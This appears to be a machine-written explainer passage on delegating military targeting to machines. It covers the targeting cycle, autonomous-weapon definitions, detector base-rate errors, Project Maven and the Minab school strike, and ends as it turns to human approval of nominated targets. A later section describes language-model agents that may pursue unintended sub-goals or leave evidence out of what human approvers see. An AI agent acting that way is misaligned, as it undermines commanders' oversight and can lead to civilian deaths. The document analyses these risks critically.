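# Partial delegation of military targeting to machines: automated intelligence analysis, automatic interception and autonomous attack on limited classes of target

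## The steps of targeting and the ways to share them with a machine

Military targeting is the process of choosing what to attack, matching a weapon to it and judging the result. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* (2021) defines a target as an entity or object that a force considers for possible engagement or other action, so a bridge, a radar or a person can become a target long before anyone fires. Engagement means using force against a particular target.

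Machines have done parts of targeting for decades. Today software sifts surveillance data and proposes targets, air defences fire when preset conditions are met, interceptor drones finish an attack that an operator approved, and some weapons search for one kind of object, such as a radar, and strike it unaided. In all these cases people set the aims of the campaign, and they at least decide what kind of object a weapon may attack and deploy it. The machine does some of the steps in between, and which ones it does matters more than whether it is called autonomous.

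### One launcher in six steps

Air forces commonly break an attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The list grew out of a prediction by General Ronald Fogleman, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, who said in October 1996 that early in the 21st century it would be possible to "find, fix or track, and target anything that moves". Others later added "engage" and "assess", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000).

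Suppose a force is under fire from ballistic missiles and wants to destroy a mobile launcher, a heavy truck that drives out of hiding, fires and leaves. Finding it is a job for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR), which collects and interprets data about an adversary and the area of operations. A satellite or drone detects a large vehicle in a wooded valley that was empty the day before. To fix the target, analysts determine exactly where the vehicle is and whether it is a launcher. Armies call confirming that it is a launcher positive identification, but not all assign it to the same step. Italy, in a reservation to NATO's joint targeting doctrine (2016), tied it to the fix step, but only for targets that appear at short notice.

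Sensors then track the truck as it moves, and if they lose it under the trees, the search starts again. In the fourth step, confusingly also called "target", staff choose a weapon, check who lives along the road, compare the plan with the rules of engagement and get a decision from someone with the authority to make it. An aircraft then engages the truck. Afterwards, somebody has to assess whether the strike destroyed the truck, whether the truck was actually a launcher, and whether anyone else was hurt.

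### The longer cycle around the attack

People make many of the choices that lead to the truck's destruction before a drone sees it. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), condenses several published doctrines into a targeting cycle of four phases. Commanders first set overall goals. Staff then identify targets, draw up lists and choose means of attack. In the third phase, mission execution, forces identify and attack the target, and in the fourth they assess the effect. For the launcher, commanders decide in phase 1 that stopping the missile fire takes priority over, say, cutting the railway, and staff put launchers of this type on a list in phase 2. The six steps fall mostly in phase 3, with assessment continuing into phase 4. In practice,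 the phases overlap and loop back, and a decision to use force can originate in any of the first three.

NATO's version has six phases. Ekelhof (2018), in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, reconstructed how they work from doctrine, from courses and exercises she attended, and from conversations with more than fifty practitioners. The find-to-assess sequence falls within the fifth phase. Target selection starts much earlier, when NATO's political council approves broad sets of targets, and continues through the second phase. In that phase, staff analyse how the parts of an enemy system work together, which can take months. They also vet the intelligence, validate each target against law and objectives, nominate it and rank it. A target nomination is a proposal, by a person or software, to attack a particular object or person. A commander accepts, rejects or suspends each nomination. Ekelhof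 reports an estimate that intelligence personnel do 85 to 90 percent of targeting.

She concludes that people who worry about human control should look at the whole targeting process instead of fixating on the weapon. This is persuasive for planned attacks but less so for self-defence, a limit she does not mention, because systems such as the Phalanx ship-defence gun respond to threats that were not listed in advance through an elaborate process.

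The launcher also shows the difference between deliberate and dynamic targeting. Targeting is deliberate when there is time to put the target into a plan or the schedule of air missions, and dynamic when the target turns up too late for that. The U.S. Air Force warns against equating deliberate targeting with fixed targets and dynamic targeting with mobile ones. If intelligence shows that the truck returns to the same shed every night, planners can schedule a strike on it days ahead. A radio mast first noticed this morning is a dynamic target, although it will never move. The distinction matters for delegation because identification, weapon choice and legal checks must be done in whatever time is available during dynamic targeting, and the temptation to let a machine do them is strongest then.

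### Degrees of delegation

A drone can take off, navigate and land by itself without having any part in choosing what to attack. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, therefore follow earlier writers in attaching autonomy to functions and not to whole vehicles. In their comparison, a machine that tracks a target a person has identified raises far fewer concerns than one that finds the target and then hands the tracking to a person. Both arrangements divide the work between human and machine, but only in the second does the machine choose the target.

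For any one step there are roughly five degrees of delegation. A machine informs when it shows people data and leaves the conclusion to them. It recommends when it puts forward a conclusion or a course of action. It can act after approval, which means that a person has agreed to this particular instance. Under supervision it goes ahead by default while somebody watches and can stop it. It acts alone when nobody is in a position to intervene, perhaps because the radio link has failed, perhaps because the force never meant anyone to. Applied to the launcher, the degrees look like this:

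| Step | Informs | Recommends | Acts after approval | Acts under supervision | Acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Marks large vehicles in images | Proposes where to search next | Sends a drone there once an analyst agrees | Redirects drones; an analyst can recall them | Searches with nobody watching |
| Fix | Shows position and sensor readings | Suggests the label "launcher" | Records the label after an analyst confirms it | Records it at once; an analyst can delete it | Records it unchecked |
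| Track | Plots the truck's route | Suggests which sensor should take over | Switches sensors on consent | Switches by itself; an operator can overrule | Follows the truck unaided |
| Target | Lists weapons in range and nearby houses | Ranks the weapons | Assigns one when the commander signs | Assigns one unless the commander objects | Pairs weapon and truck itself |
| Engage | Displays the aim point | Signals a suitable moment | Fires on an operator's consent | Fires unless an operator stops it | Fires with no one able to step in |
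| Assess | Shows images from before and after | Suggests "destroyed" or "strike again" | Closes the case when an analyst agrees | Closes it; an analyst can reopen it | Closes it, or starts a second attack |

The stakes within a column differ greatly from row to row. A drone left to search a valley alone may waste some fuel, but one left to fire alone may kill people. Errors also carry over from one step to the next. If the software at the fix step has labelled a crane truck as a launcher, even flawless tracking will leave the officer who approves the shot with the wrong target. That approval protects the crane driver only if the officer has the time, the evidence and the inclination to look again. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes a second look less likely.

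Public debate reduces most of this to three phrases. A human is "in the loop" when the machine waits for approval, "on the loop" when it acts under supervision and "out of the loop" when it acts alone. These phrases do not specify which step of targeting is involved, and they blur the difference between starting an action and agreeing to one. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its joint targeting doctrine without publishing it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carried Bloomberg's account of the document, reports that it describes current "human in the loop" systems as ones in which a human initiates actions, and envisages a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Software that proposes an attack and waits for a signature fits neither description well, though most people would say that it keeps a human in the loop. A Pentagon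 official replied to the report that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", but how much that covers depends on which decisions count as critical.

The phrase also does not appear in US weapons policy, though many people think it states a rule there. The think tank CSIS pointed this out before the policy's 2023 revision, in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. Horowitz (2025), who had been the Pentagon official responsible for the revision, made the same correction three years after CSIS in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

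### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The first two columns of the table describe a decision support system, which is software that gives people information, forecasts or recommendations but does not itself apply force. Blanchard and Bruun distinguish these systems from autonomous weapons in two ways. First, autonomous weapons operate only in mission execution, while decision support can be used in any phase of the targeting cycle, although they suspect that its use for setting overall goals is still more hoped for than practised. Second, decision support helps a person decide about a particular target, while an autonomous weapon carries out a decision that people made earlier in general terms ("launchers of this type, in this area") and selects the particular object itself. Saying that a machine "decides" is shorthand for this selection. Lundgren and Wood would rather avoid the word because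 machines only execute processes.

The usual reference for the weapons themselves is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09), which dates from 2012. The 2023 version defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets ..." (quoted in DefenseScoop, *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). The 2012 version used "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted the deletion of "human", but it changes the meaning little because the directive defines an operator as a person.

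Operator-supervised systems are autonomous weapons that a person watches and can override, but they need no approval for each shot. A semi-autonomous weapon may engage only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. It does not require a continuous link to the operator, so a missile that a pilot fires at one chosen launcher is semi-autonomous even if nobody can call it back.

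The phrase "specific target groups" is the weak point in the directive's definition. The directive's examples are a particular flight of aircraft, a particular formation of tanks and a particular flotilla. Noah Tan, in Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (July 2026), imagines a drone swarm sent against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. The directive doesn't say whether the swarm may hunt them one by one, or how it would know that a lone tank belonged to the original group. If the swarm may attack any tank it meets, it has changed in flight from a semi-autonomous weapon to an autonomous one, without any change to its software.

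Classification also depends on how a force operates the equipment. The American Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator engages the selected target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system does so independently. Blanchard and Bruun therefore doubt that autonomous weapons and decision support can be strictly separated at the execution stage. Tan, writing in Just Security, gives the example of the Altius drone made by the US company Anduril. The firm markets it as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on each engagement. A definition based on what a machine "can" do classifies it by its capability, even if its owners restrict how it is used.

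Britain used to define autonomy more narrowly than the United States. Ministry of Defence doctrine of 2017, which Lundgren and Wood quote, reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and added that the UK possessed no fully autonomous weapons and had no intention of developing them. Hardly anything in service could have met that standard. The US definition already covers missile interception systems, missiles that home on radars and even landmines, some of which are decades old. The same weapon could therefore be autonomous under the US definition but not under the British one. The British doctrine of 2022 softened the wording but did not go as far as the US definition.

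Lundgren and Wood suspect that the narrow definition served a political purpose by letting the government reject autonomous weapons without giving anything up. They also object to definitions that require a machine to rewrite its own rules. Such a weapon could hardly pass the legal review that international law requires for new weapons, so these definitions settle the moral and legal argument in advance. They criticize the broad definition too, because read literally it covers a chatbot that picks people online and "engages" them with propaganda. They propose keeping a broad definition as a base and then stating, for each system, which functions are autonomous, to what degree, and what the system attacks.

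The US definition seems best used to sort weapons into categories, since it indicates little about risk until someone adds the details. It is widely used, and the UN experts' characterisation of lethal autonomous weapons largely follows it, but agreement goes no further. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) finds no accepted benchmark for calling a machine fully autonomous and treats autonomy as a spectrum. The US wording is also under review, as the White House ordered the Pentagon in 2026 to update the directive within 90 days.

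### Errors, duties and arguments that do not transfer

When people authorise a weapon to attack a kind of object, they name a target class, such as mobile missile launchers. The machine cannot detect the class directly, so it uses a target profile, the sensor pattern that it treats as a sign that an object belongs to the class, such as a certain outline in an infrared image or a certain radio emission. The profile never matches the class perfectly. A crane truck that fits the profile of a launcher, for example, is a false positive, an object wrongly identified as a target.

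What happens next depends on how much is delegated. Blanchard and Bruun describe an autonomous weapon's path to harm as direct, because the system attacks the truck unless something prevents it. Decision support leads to harm indirectly, since a person must first believe the output and then act on it. The safeguards for autonomous weapons are limits fixed in advance on target types, area and duration, or a means of stopping the attack. For decision support, the safeguard is users' ability to challenge, correct or ignore the output.

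International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, imposes three duties on attackers. Distinction requires them to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precautions are the feasible steps attackers must take to avoid or at least reduce that harm. In the NATO process that Ekelhof describes, staff apply distinction when they clear the target list, the commander weighs proportionality with the help of a collateral damage estimate, and the unit that flies the mission plans precautions again in more detail. When a weapon finds a truck-mounted launcher on its own, somebody has to make these judgements before the weapon is fired, without having seen the truck or knowing what traffic will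 be on the road.

Different divisions of labour thus fail in different ways. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that criticisms of one kind of military AI therefore often do not apply to another. Facial recognition software can be criticised for bias against people who look a certain way. That criticism hardly applies to software that transcribes intercepted radio talk, which may instead misread a harmless local expression as a threat. Programs that nominate targets let people offload the weighty decision of whom to attack. A weapon with "last mile" autonomy, which steers itself only at the end of an attack and within limits that people have set, mostly raises simpler questions about whether it is reliable and predictable. When aircraft plan and fly whole missions, a human commanding several of them may be overloaded or may come to look like the bottleneck.

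The argument holds best for criticisms of human behaviour. Automation bias is a serious criticism of a system whose output a tired officer approves at a desk, but it doesn't apply to a missile already in flight, because no one is approving its output. The argument holds less well for criticisms of the underlying software. Wood and colleagues concede in a note that intelligence software and target-nominating software can make the same mistakes and that only the consequences differ. Blanchard and Bruun list weaknesses that decision support shares with any weapon that uses AI, including opacity, poor battlefield data and failure in environments the system wasn't designed for. An image classifier that confuses crane trucks with launchers will do so both on an analyst's computer and in a weapon, but in the weapon there may be no person to catch the mistake.

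The main arrangements now in use or development occupy different places on this grid:

| Arrangement | Steps in which the machine takes part | Usual degree of delegation | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated analysis of surveillance data | Find, fix, track | Informs | Interpret the output and decide what deserves attention |
| Machine-proposed targets | Target nomination, before or during an operation | Recommends | Approve or reject each proposal |
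| Air and missile defences with preset engagement criteria | Find to engage | Acts after approval or under supervision, depending on the mode | Set the conditions for firing, choose the mode, approve or stop shots |
| Terminal guidance and interceptor drones | The end of track, and engage | Acts after approval | Select the target and approve the attack |
| Weapons that search for one target class | Find to engage | Acts alone after launch | Choose class, area and time beforehand |

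## Automated analysis of surveillance data

Armed forces began to automate intelligence analysis because they were collecting far more data than people could review. Joseph Votel, the general who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, recalls in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* that his staff often left information "on the floor" because there were too few analysts. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review the images its satellites take in a day, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*.

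Software reduces surveillance data to a short list of things worth a person's attention. It detects objects, links the detections into tracks, merges reports from different sensors and raises an alert when something fits a rule. Each stage works on the output of the one before, so errors carry over from one stage to the next.

### From sensor to alert

Detection starts with raw sensor data, such as drone video of a valley where a mobile launcher is hidden. A computer-vision model trained on thousands of labelled images draws a box around each possible object in the video frames and gives it a label, such as "launcher", and a confidence score. Someone must set the minimum score for a detection to appear on the analyst's screen. Raising this threshold filters out crane trucks mislabelled as launchers, but it also filters out real launchers under camouflage nets. If only the label is passed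 to the next stage, the people or software there can't tell how uncertain the detection was.

Radar software calculates the position and speed of objects from their echoes, often with little indication of what the objects are. Signals software processes intercepted transmissions. For example, Wood and colleagues describe a product from the US company Primer that, according to its marketing, filters music out of intercepted audio, translates Russian speech and summarises it in bullet points. The analyst might not notice a mistranslated word, because the summary would read as smoothly as a correct one.

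Tracking software links separate detections of an object into a record of its movements. It uses the time and place of each detection to predict where the object will be next, then matches that prediction with a new detection. The result is a labelled line on a map. If a launcher and a timber lorry drive into a wood together and come out in the opposite order, the software may swap their labels. It will then record the lorry's positions accurately, but as those of the launcher. The software can also split one journey into two tracks, so that an analyst counts two launchers.

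Fusion merges the reports of different sensors into one entry per object. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) gives the example of a radar that measures a vehicle at 45 miles per hour while a camera tracker measures 38. The sensors may be tracking one vehicle with different delays and from different angles, or two vehicles. Wrongly merging two objects can attribute a launcher's radio signal to a passing bus, and wrongly splitting one launcher into two creates a launcher that does not exist. Fusion can also make weak evidence look strong, because a drone crew's report and an intelligence summary based on the same blurred image appear on the map as two sources that agree.

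In the last stage, a user writes a rule and the software sends an alert when the merged picture matches it. Wood and colleagues note that Palantir, a US data-analysis company, advertises this function for its product MetaConstellation. A user might request an alert for any launcher that stops within two kilometres of a known firing site. The alert then depends on all the earlier steps and on the list of firing sites, which may be years old. If the enemy moves to a new site, the software sends no alert, and the screen looks the same as when there is no activity.

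### What an alert is worth

Even a good detector produces mostly false alerts when the thing it looks for is rare. Recall is the share of the launchers present that the detector flags. Precision is the share of its alerts that are right. With TP for true alerts, FP for false alerts and FN for launchers missed:

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

The false-positive rate is the share of non-target vehicles that the detector flags as targets. It is easy to confuse with the share of alerts that are wrong, but the two can differ greatly.

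Suppose 10,000 vehicles pass in a day and 100 of them are launchers. A detector with 95 percent recall flags 95 launchers and misses 5. If its false-positive rate is 2 percent, it also flags 198 of the 9,900 other vehicles. The analyst gets 293 alerts, of which 95 are right, so precision is 32 percent. About two out of three alerts are false, although someone who knew only the false-positive rate would expect nearly every alert to be a launcher.

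Precision depends on the base rate, the proportion of launchers in the traffic. With 10 launchers among the 10,000 vehicles, the same detector's precision drops below 5 percent, and with 1,000 it rises to 84 percent. A detector's precision on a test range full of military vehicles is therefore a poor guide to its precision on a civilian motorway. Accuracy, the share of all vehicles classified correctly, is an even worse guide. In the original example the detector classifies 9,797 of 10,000 vehicles correctly, an accuracy of 98 percent, but a program that never flagged anything would score 99 percent.

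A second sensor can eliminate most false alerts. If a radar with the same error rates examines the 293 flagged vehicles, it confirms about 90 of the 95 launchers and only 4 of the 198 others. Raising an alert only when both sensors agree therefore increases precision to 96 percent, but misses another five launchers. Each independent detection multiplies the odds that a vehicle is a launcher by 0.95/0.02, or 47.5. The odds start at 1 to 99, rise to about 1 to 2 after the camera's alert and reach about 23 to 1 after the radar's. A force more concerned about misses could raise an alert when either sensor flags a vehicle, but it would then face almost 400 false alerts a day.

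| Arrangement | Launchers flagged (of 100) | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 95 | 198 | 32% |
| Two independent sensors, both must agree | 90 | 4 | 96% |
| Both must agree, but half of the camera's false alerts also fool the radar | 90 | about 100 | 47% |
| Two independent sensors, either is enough | almost 100 | 392 | 20% |

The third row is more realistic than the second. Two sensors are independent only if an error by one doesn't make an error by the other more likely. Adding sensors that share a weakness increases confidence by more than the extra evidence justifies. A crane truck is long and heavy and carries a large metal boom, so it may resemble a launcher both in a photograph and on radar. Decoys are designed to cause the same error in several sensors. Two image models may have learned from the same badly labelled pictures, and heavy rain can degrade several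 sensors at once. An analyst who sees a box already marked "launcher" is also less independent a judge of the image than one who sees it unmarked.

### Project Maven, 2017 to 2026

The best-documented attempt to automate this analysis at scale is Project Maven, a Pentagon programme. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) recounts its history, drawing on a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel, wanted to use AI to go through drone video. A colleague paid a start-up $120,000 to train a model on unclassified footage. In the resulting demonstration, a white dot appeared on the screen whenever a certain object came into view. This persuaded Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, who approved the project in April 2017.

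The first accuracy figures differ. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* relays a report that, a week into combat trials in the Middle East, the software identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 percent accuracy. According to Kraus, special operators in Somalia found it useless and disconnected it. It later began to help, and during one raid it detected a person hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had missed, but more than half of its detections were still wrong. Both figures could be true, since a detector can be right about most objects while most of its alerts are false. The figures are for models that are about nine years old, so they don't show how accurate current models are.

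Google, an early contractor, declined to renew its contract after its employees protested in 2018. Palantir's prototype for displaying the detections with maps and other data grew into the Maven Smart System (MSS). In 2020 the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps began testing it for targeting. That summer in North Carolina, software scanned satellite images and suggested a decommissioned tank as a target. Soldiers confirmed it before the system sent a message to a rocket launcher, according to OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024). After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the corps used Maven to pass "points of interest" to the Ukrainians, 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest day. Kraus calls the term a euphemism for potential targets, meant to avoid implying that the United States was fighting Russia directly.

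"Maven" now means the wider programme, including its target-recognition models, and MSS is the platform on which people see the results. CSIS describes a single map that combines satellite and drone imagery, radar, intercepted signals and documents. The version at US Central Command drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Vision models put yellow boxes around possible targets in live video, and users check the labels. The same interface lists aircraft or weapons that could attack a selected target, ranks them and transmits the order to strike. Analysts and targeting officers thus now use the same screen, which makes it harder to say where analysis stops.

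Language models, which came later, let users ask questions about the data in plain English, search uploaded documents and look for patterns across thousands of detections. Anthropic's Claude was the first such model in MSS. In 2026 Anthropic refused to drop contract terms against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have agreed to provide their models on classified networks, though CSIS could not say which of them MSS would use. Replacing the model can change how every tool built on it behaves, so tests done with the old model no longer establish how reliable those tools are.

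MSS grew from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September, a senior Pentagon official told a conference covered in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). The official attributed the growth partly to the war with Iran that began in February. In March the deputy defense secretary ordered that MSS become a programme of record, which gives it a regular place in the budget. The Marine Corps had licences only for certain commands until October, when it opened the system to all of them, including the reserves. The system processes about 6 million pages of text a day, according to defense officials cited in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026).

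*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes how the XVIII Airborne Corps developed MSS through Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that end with live fire at practice targets. It reports that the corps, using MSS, matched the performance of the American cell that handled urgent targets in the Iraq war, which is widely regarded as the most efficient in US history. The corps had about 20 people in its targeting cell, whereas the earlier cell had the benefit of more than 2,000 staff.

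This is impressive, but the comparison is between an exercise and a war. It may also count different people, since at least 21 companies helped develop the software, and the people who label images or repair models do not sit in the targeting cell. Probasco writes about how the army managed to build such a system and deliberately leaves out operational details, so her study is much better evidence about organisation than about whether targets are identified correctly. She also mentions the army's hope that units will make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, choosing or dismissing targets. If a cell of 20 did nothing else and shared the decisions equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

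The director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which runs Maven's image analysis, said that one unit in an exercise had gone from sensing a target to engaging it in minutes instead of hours, according to Breaking Defense (2025). Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA’s Whitworth Says* reports that he also said computer vision had helped analysts go through 40 percent more imagery in a year. In the war with Iran, Pentagon officials credit the Maven Smart System (MSS) with helping to strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in 38 days.

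None of these numbers measures how often the software is right. NGA formally evaluates its models, and MeriTalk reports that it has accredited two of them, one from Maven. But a count of targets struck includes the mistaken ones, and CSIS gives no error rate to support its view that MSS can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor". The software probably does save labour, since the old process involved copying data by hand between eight or nine systems. Outsiders cannot check whether targeting has remained as precise at the new speed.

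### Changed terrain, old records and missing context

An image model learns to recognize launchers or people partly by what usually surrounds them in its training pictures. *Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book, reports that models with a success rate of 70 percent in Afghanistan fell to 30 percent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. In Ukraine the software struggled with snow and with tanks whose turrets had been blown off. These models are old too, but newer ones still learn from surroundings in the same way.

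A modest decline in a detector's performance can overwhelm an analyst with false alerts. If bad weather cuts the recall of the detector in the worked example to 60 percent and raises its false-positive rate to 5 percent, it produces 60 true alerts and 495 false ones, and its precision falls from 32 to 11 percent.

Soldiers in Probasco's study noticed that an algorithm had got worse as the weather changed, and they worked with the developers to improve it. The corps had organised development in 90-day cycles, which made such repairs possible. Retraining needs labelled pictures of the new conditions, and training a single algorithm might take 10,000 of them. Somebody also has to notice the problem, which is harder when the algorithm misses targets than when it raises false alerts. People report false alerts because they are annoying, but they don't find out about a missed launcher until it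 fires.

Old records cause a different kind of failure, which better image recognition alone does not prevent. On 28 February 2026, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The fullest account, the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), relies on unnamed officials involved in a Pentagon investigation whose report remains unpublished, so the details may change.

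The school stood on land that had been part of a military compound. Commercial satellite images showed walls between the school and the compound by 2017 and children's play markings by 2018. According to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*, a US analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main database for developing targets. No one updated that database after later reviews of the building.

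Some staff at Central Command expected Maven to catch outdated or conflicting intelligence, and it did not. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting, adds that Maven had helped to cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. No one from the teams that assess danger to civilians reviewed the site. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that nothing indicated a fault in its software. There is no evidence of a malfunction, but the people who relied on the system assumed it made a check that it did not make, and they had less time to make the check themselves. Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies.

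Software can also identify every object correctly and still leave the analyst with the wrong idea of what is happening. During the withdrawal from Kabul in 2021, a US drone strike on a car killed 10 civilians. Maven played no part in it, and a member of the Maven team later claimed that the victims would have lived if AI had been analysing the drone's video. That is possible, because a detector might have spotted people the crew overlooked. But the crew's central mistake was to think an aid worker was a bomber, and a correct label on his car would not have revealed his job. To find that out, analysts need other information and, above all, a reason to look for it.

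### Language-model agents

Until recently, people decided beforehand what such software would look for by choosing the labels, setting the thresholds and writing the alert rules. An agent, which combines a large language model with a memory and tools such as database searches, instead plans a step, carries it out and examines the result, repeating this loop until it has met its goal. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a set of agents that will continuously scan intelligence feeds and give commanders targeting options "within seconds". Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options* (2026) quotes the Pentagon's assurance that the network does not select or strike targets autonomously.

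Davidovic, a philosopher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo and the University of Iowa, thinks this kind of assurance means little. She argues that agents that fuse data for lethal operations take over initiative and interpretation, and that human judgment in that part of the process then has little effect. In her example, a commander who thinks one of several trucks is carrying a hostage asks the agent to find out which. The agent decides which sensors to use, when it has enough evidence and when to go back to the commander. Even if a programmer has written a rule for consulting people, the language model interprets that rule.

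The agent also divides the commander's order into smaller goals and reorders them as circumstances change, so it may pursue a goal the commander did not intend. Its memory affects how it treats new data. If shade from trees once altered the apparent colour of a vehicle, the agent may accept a lower level of confidence next time. Two situations that look identical to the commander can therefore lead to different results, and the commander cannot easily tell whether the agent had better information or made a mistake.

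She holds that humans control a strike only if somebody's judgment figures in an ordinary explanation of why it hit one target and not another. She compares the person who approves a strike to a prosecutor. If a police officer passes on the evidence against a suspect but withholds a video that proves an alibi, the wrongful charge is due mainly to the officer's selection, even though the prosecutor signed the papers. She answers two other objections similarly, arguing that human judgment during development and testing is too remote to explain a particular result, and that nobody could supervise an agent's work in real time without another AI system to interpret it.

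Many military writers draw the line between analysing data and designating or attacking targets. Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, would allow more latitude to systems that aggregate intelligence and classify sensor data, but require immediate human evaluation and approval when a system designates or engages a target. A wrong label harms nobody until someone acts on it, so people can correct it first, whereas a missile launch leaves no time for correction. The shortage of people is also worst in analysis, and without automated help, nobody watches some footage that may show civilians as well as launchers.

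That argument works only if somebody uses the interval. In the worked example, an analyst who checks 293 alerts against fresh images could discard most of the 198 false ones. The analyst then serves as the second sensor and needs to be just as independent. Stanford FSI's *Who Holds the Reins?* makes this point about oversight in general, which it considers plausible when people have their own inputs but possibly illusory when they depend on the machine's. Reviewing alerts can improve precision, but even an independent reviewer sees only what the system has put forward, and so cannot recover a launcher that the detector missed or a document that an agent left out of its summary. Davidovic's prosecutor has the same problem, and leaving the final decision to a human does not solve it.

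Davidovic's conclusion is still too sweeping. Commanders have always depended on what other people chose to show them, and older software also hides whatever falls below a threshold. She could correctly reply that a person made the selection or set the threshold in those cases, but few commanders could reconstruct either. How far an agent displaces human judgment depends a good deal on its design, for example on whether it records what it discarded and lets the reviewer open the original images. There is also little evidence on actual use, and Davidovic herself says it is unclear how far militaries have gone in using such agents for data fusion.

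The Minab strike offers evidence for both sides. The decisive error was in the data long before anyone approved the strike, so analysis was not a safe step there. But accounts of the investigation attribute the error to separate databases, haste and misplaced trust, and do not describe an agent suppressing the warning. An agent with access to both databases might have found the 2019 note. It might also have classed the note as unimportant and left it out, and the person approving the target would still not have known about it.

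Davidovic considers a ban unrealistic. She recommends new testing methods and other safeguards, including parts of the control software that no language model interprets. For example, a fixed rule could attach the date of the latest image and any conflicting report to every proposed site, regardless of how the agent interpreted them. Someone would have to enforce such rules across a large and growing number of agents, because Pentagon offices are starting to let staff build their own. A defence intelligence security official told Defense One that governing all these agents will be nearly impossible.

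## Machine-proposed targets and human approval

An alert draws an analyst's attention to an object, and a target nomination proposes attacking it. Between the alert and the nomination, software may estimate whether the object belongs to the target class, how important it is, which weapon could hit it and how many civilians might die. A person then approves or rejects the nomination. The effectiveness of this review depends mostly on how much time the reviewer has and whether they can see any information the software has not already used.

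### From alert to nomination

The software first scores each candidate by how closely it resembles known members of the target class. For a suspected headquarters, the inputs might be intercepted calls, vehicles parked outside and an old intelligence report. A score of 80 means an 80 percent probability only if somebody has checked a sample and found that about 80 in 100 candidates with that score were real headquarters. People choose the cut-off score here too.

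Ranking combines the score with the commander's priorities. Suppose a headquarters is worth 10 points to the campaign and a supply truck is worth 2. A building with a 60 percent chance of being a headquarters gets 6 points, while a truck identified with 95 percent certainty gets 1.9. This is a reasonable way to allocate attention, but it puts a building with a 40 percent chance of being something else at the top of the list, where a hurried reader may mistake its high rank for strong evidence.

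The next calculation matches the target with a weapon and a unit that can reach it in time, as the Maven Smart System does. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a Palantir conference in March 2026 that Maven also generated courses of action, including the direction of attack and the munitions. This saves staff a lot of work, but it also makes the nomination look like a finished plan when it reaches the approver, who needs more confidence to reject a plan than to leave a question open.

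To estimate civilian harm, software can map the area around the aim point that the weapon would affect, find the buildings inside it and assign each a likely number of occupants. These numbers are often averages. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’*, an April 2024 investigation of Israeli targeting, reported that software used in Gaza reduced the pre-war number of residents by the share of the neighbourhood thought to have left. If half had left, a house of ten people was counted as having five. This estimate could be right on average but wrong for every house in a street, because a family may leave or stay as a group.

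Misidentifying the target distorts the estimate more. The estimate covers civilians near a military objective, so it treats the people inside a supposed barracks as combatants. If the barracks is really a school, the estimate leaves out the pupils, and the strike looks safer than if a school had been correctly marked next to the target.

### What the approver has to establish

International humanitarian law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective, and to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not one. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) applies both duties to the American strike on the school in Minab. Confirming that the software's output is complete does not satisfy either duty.

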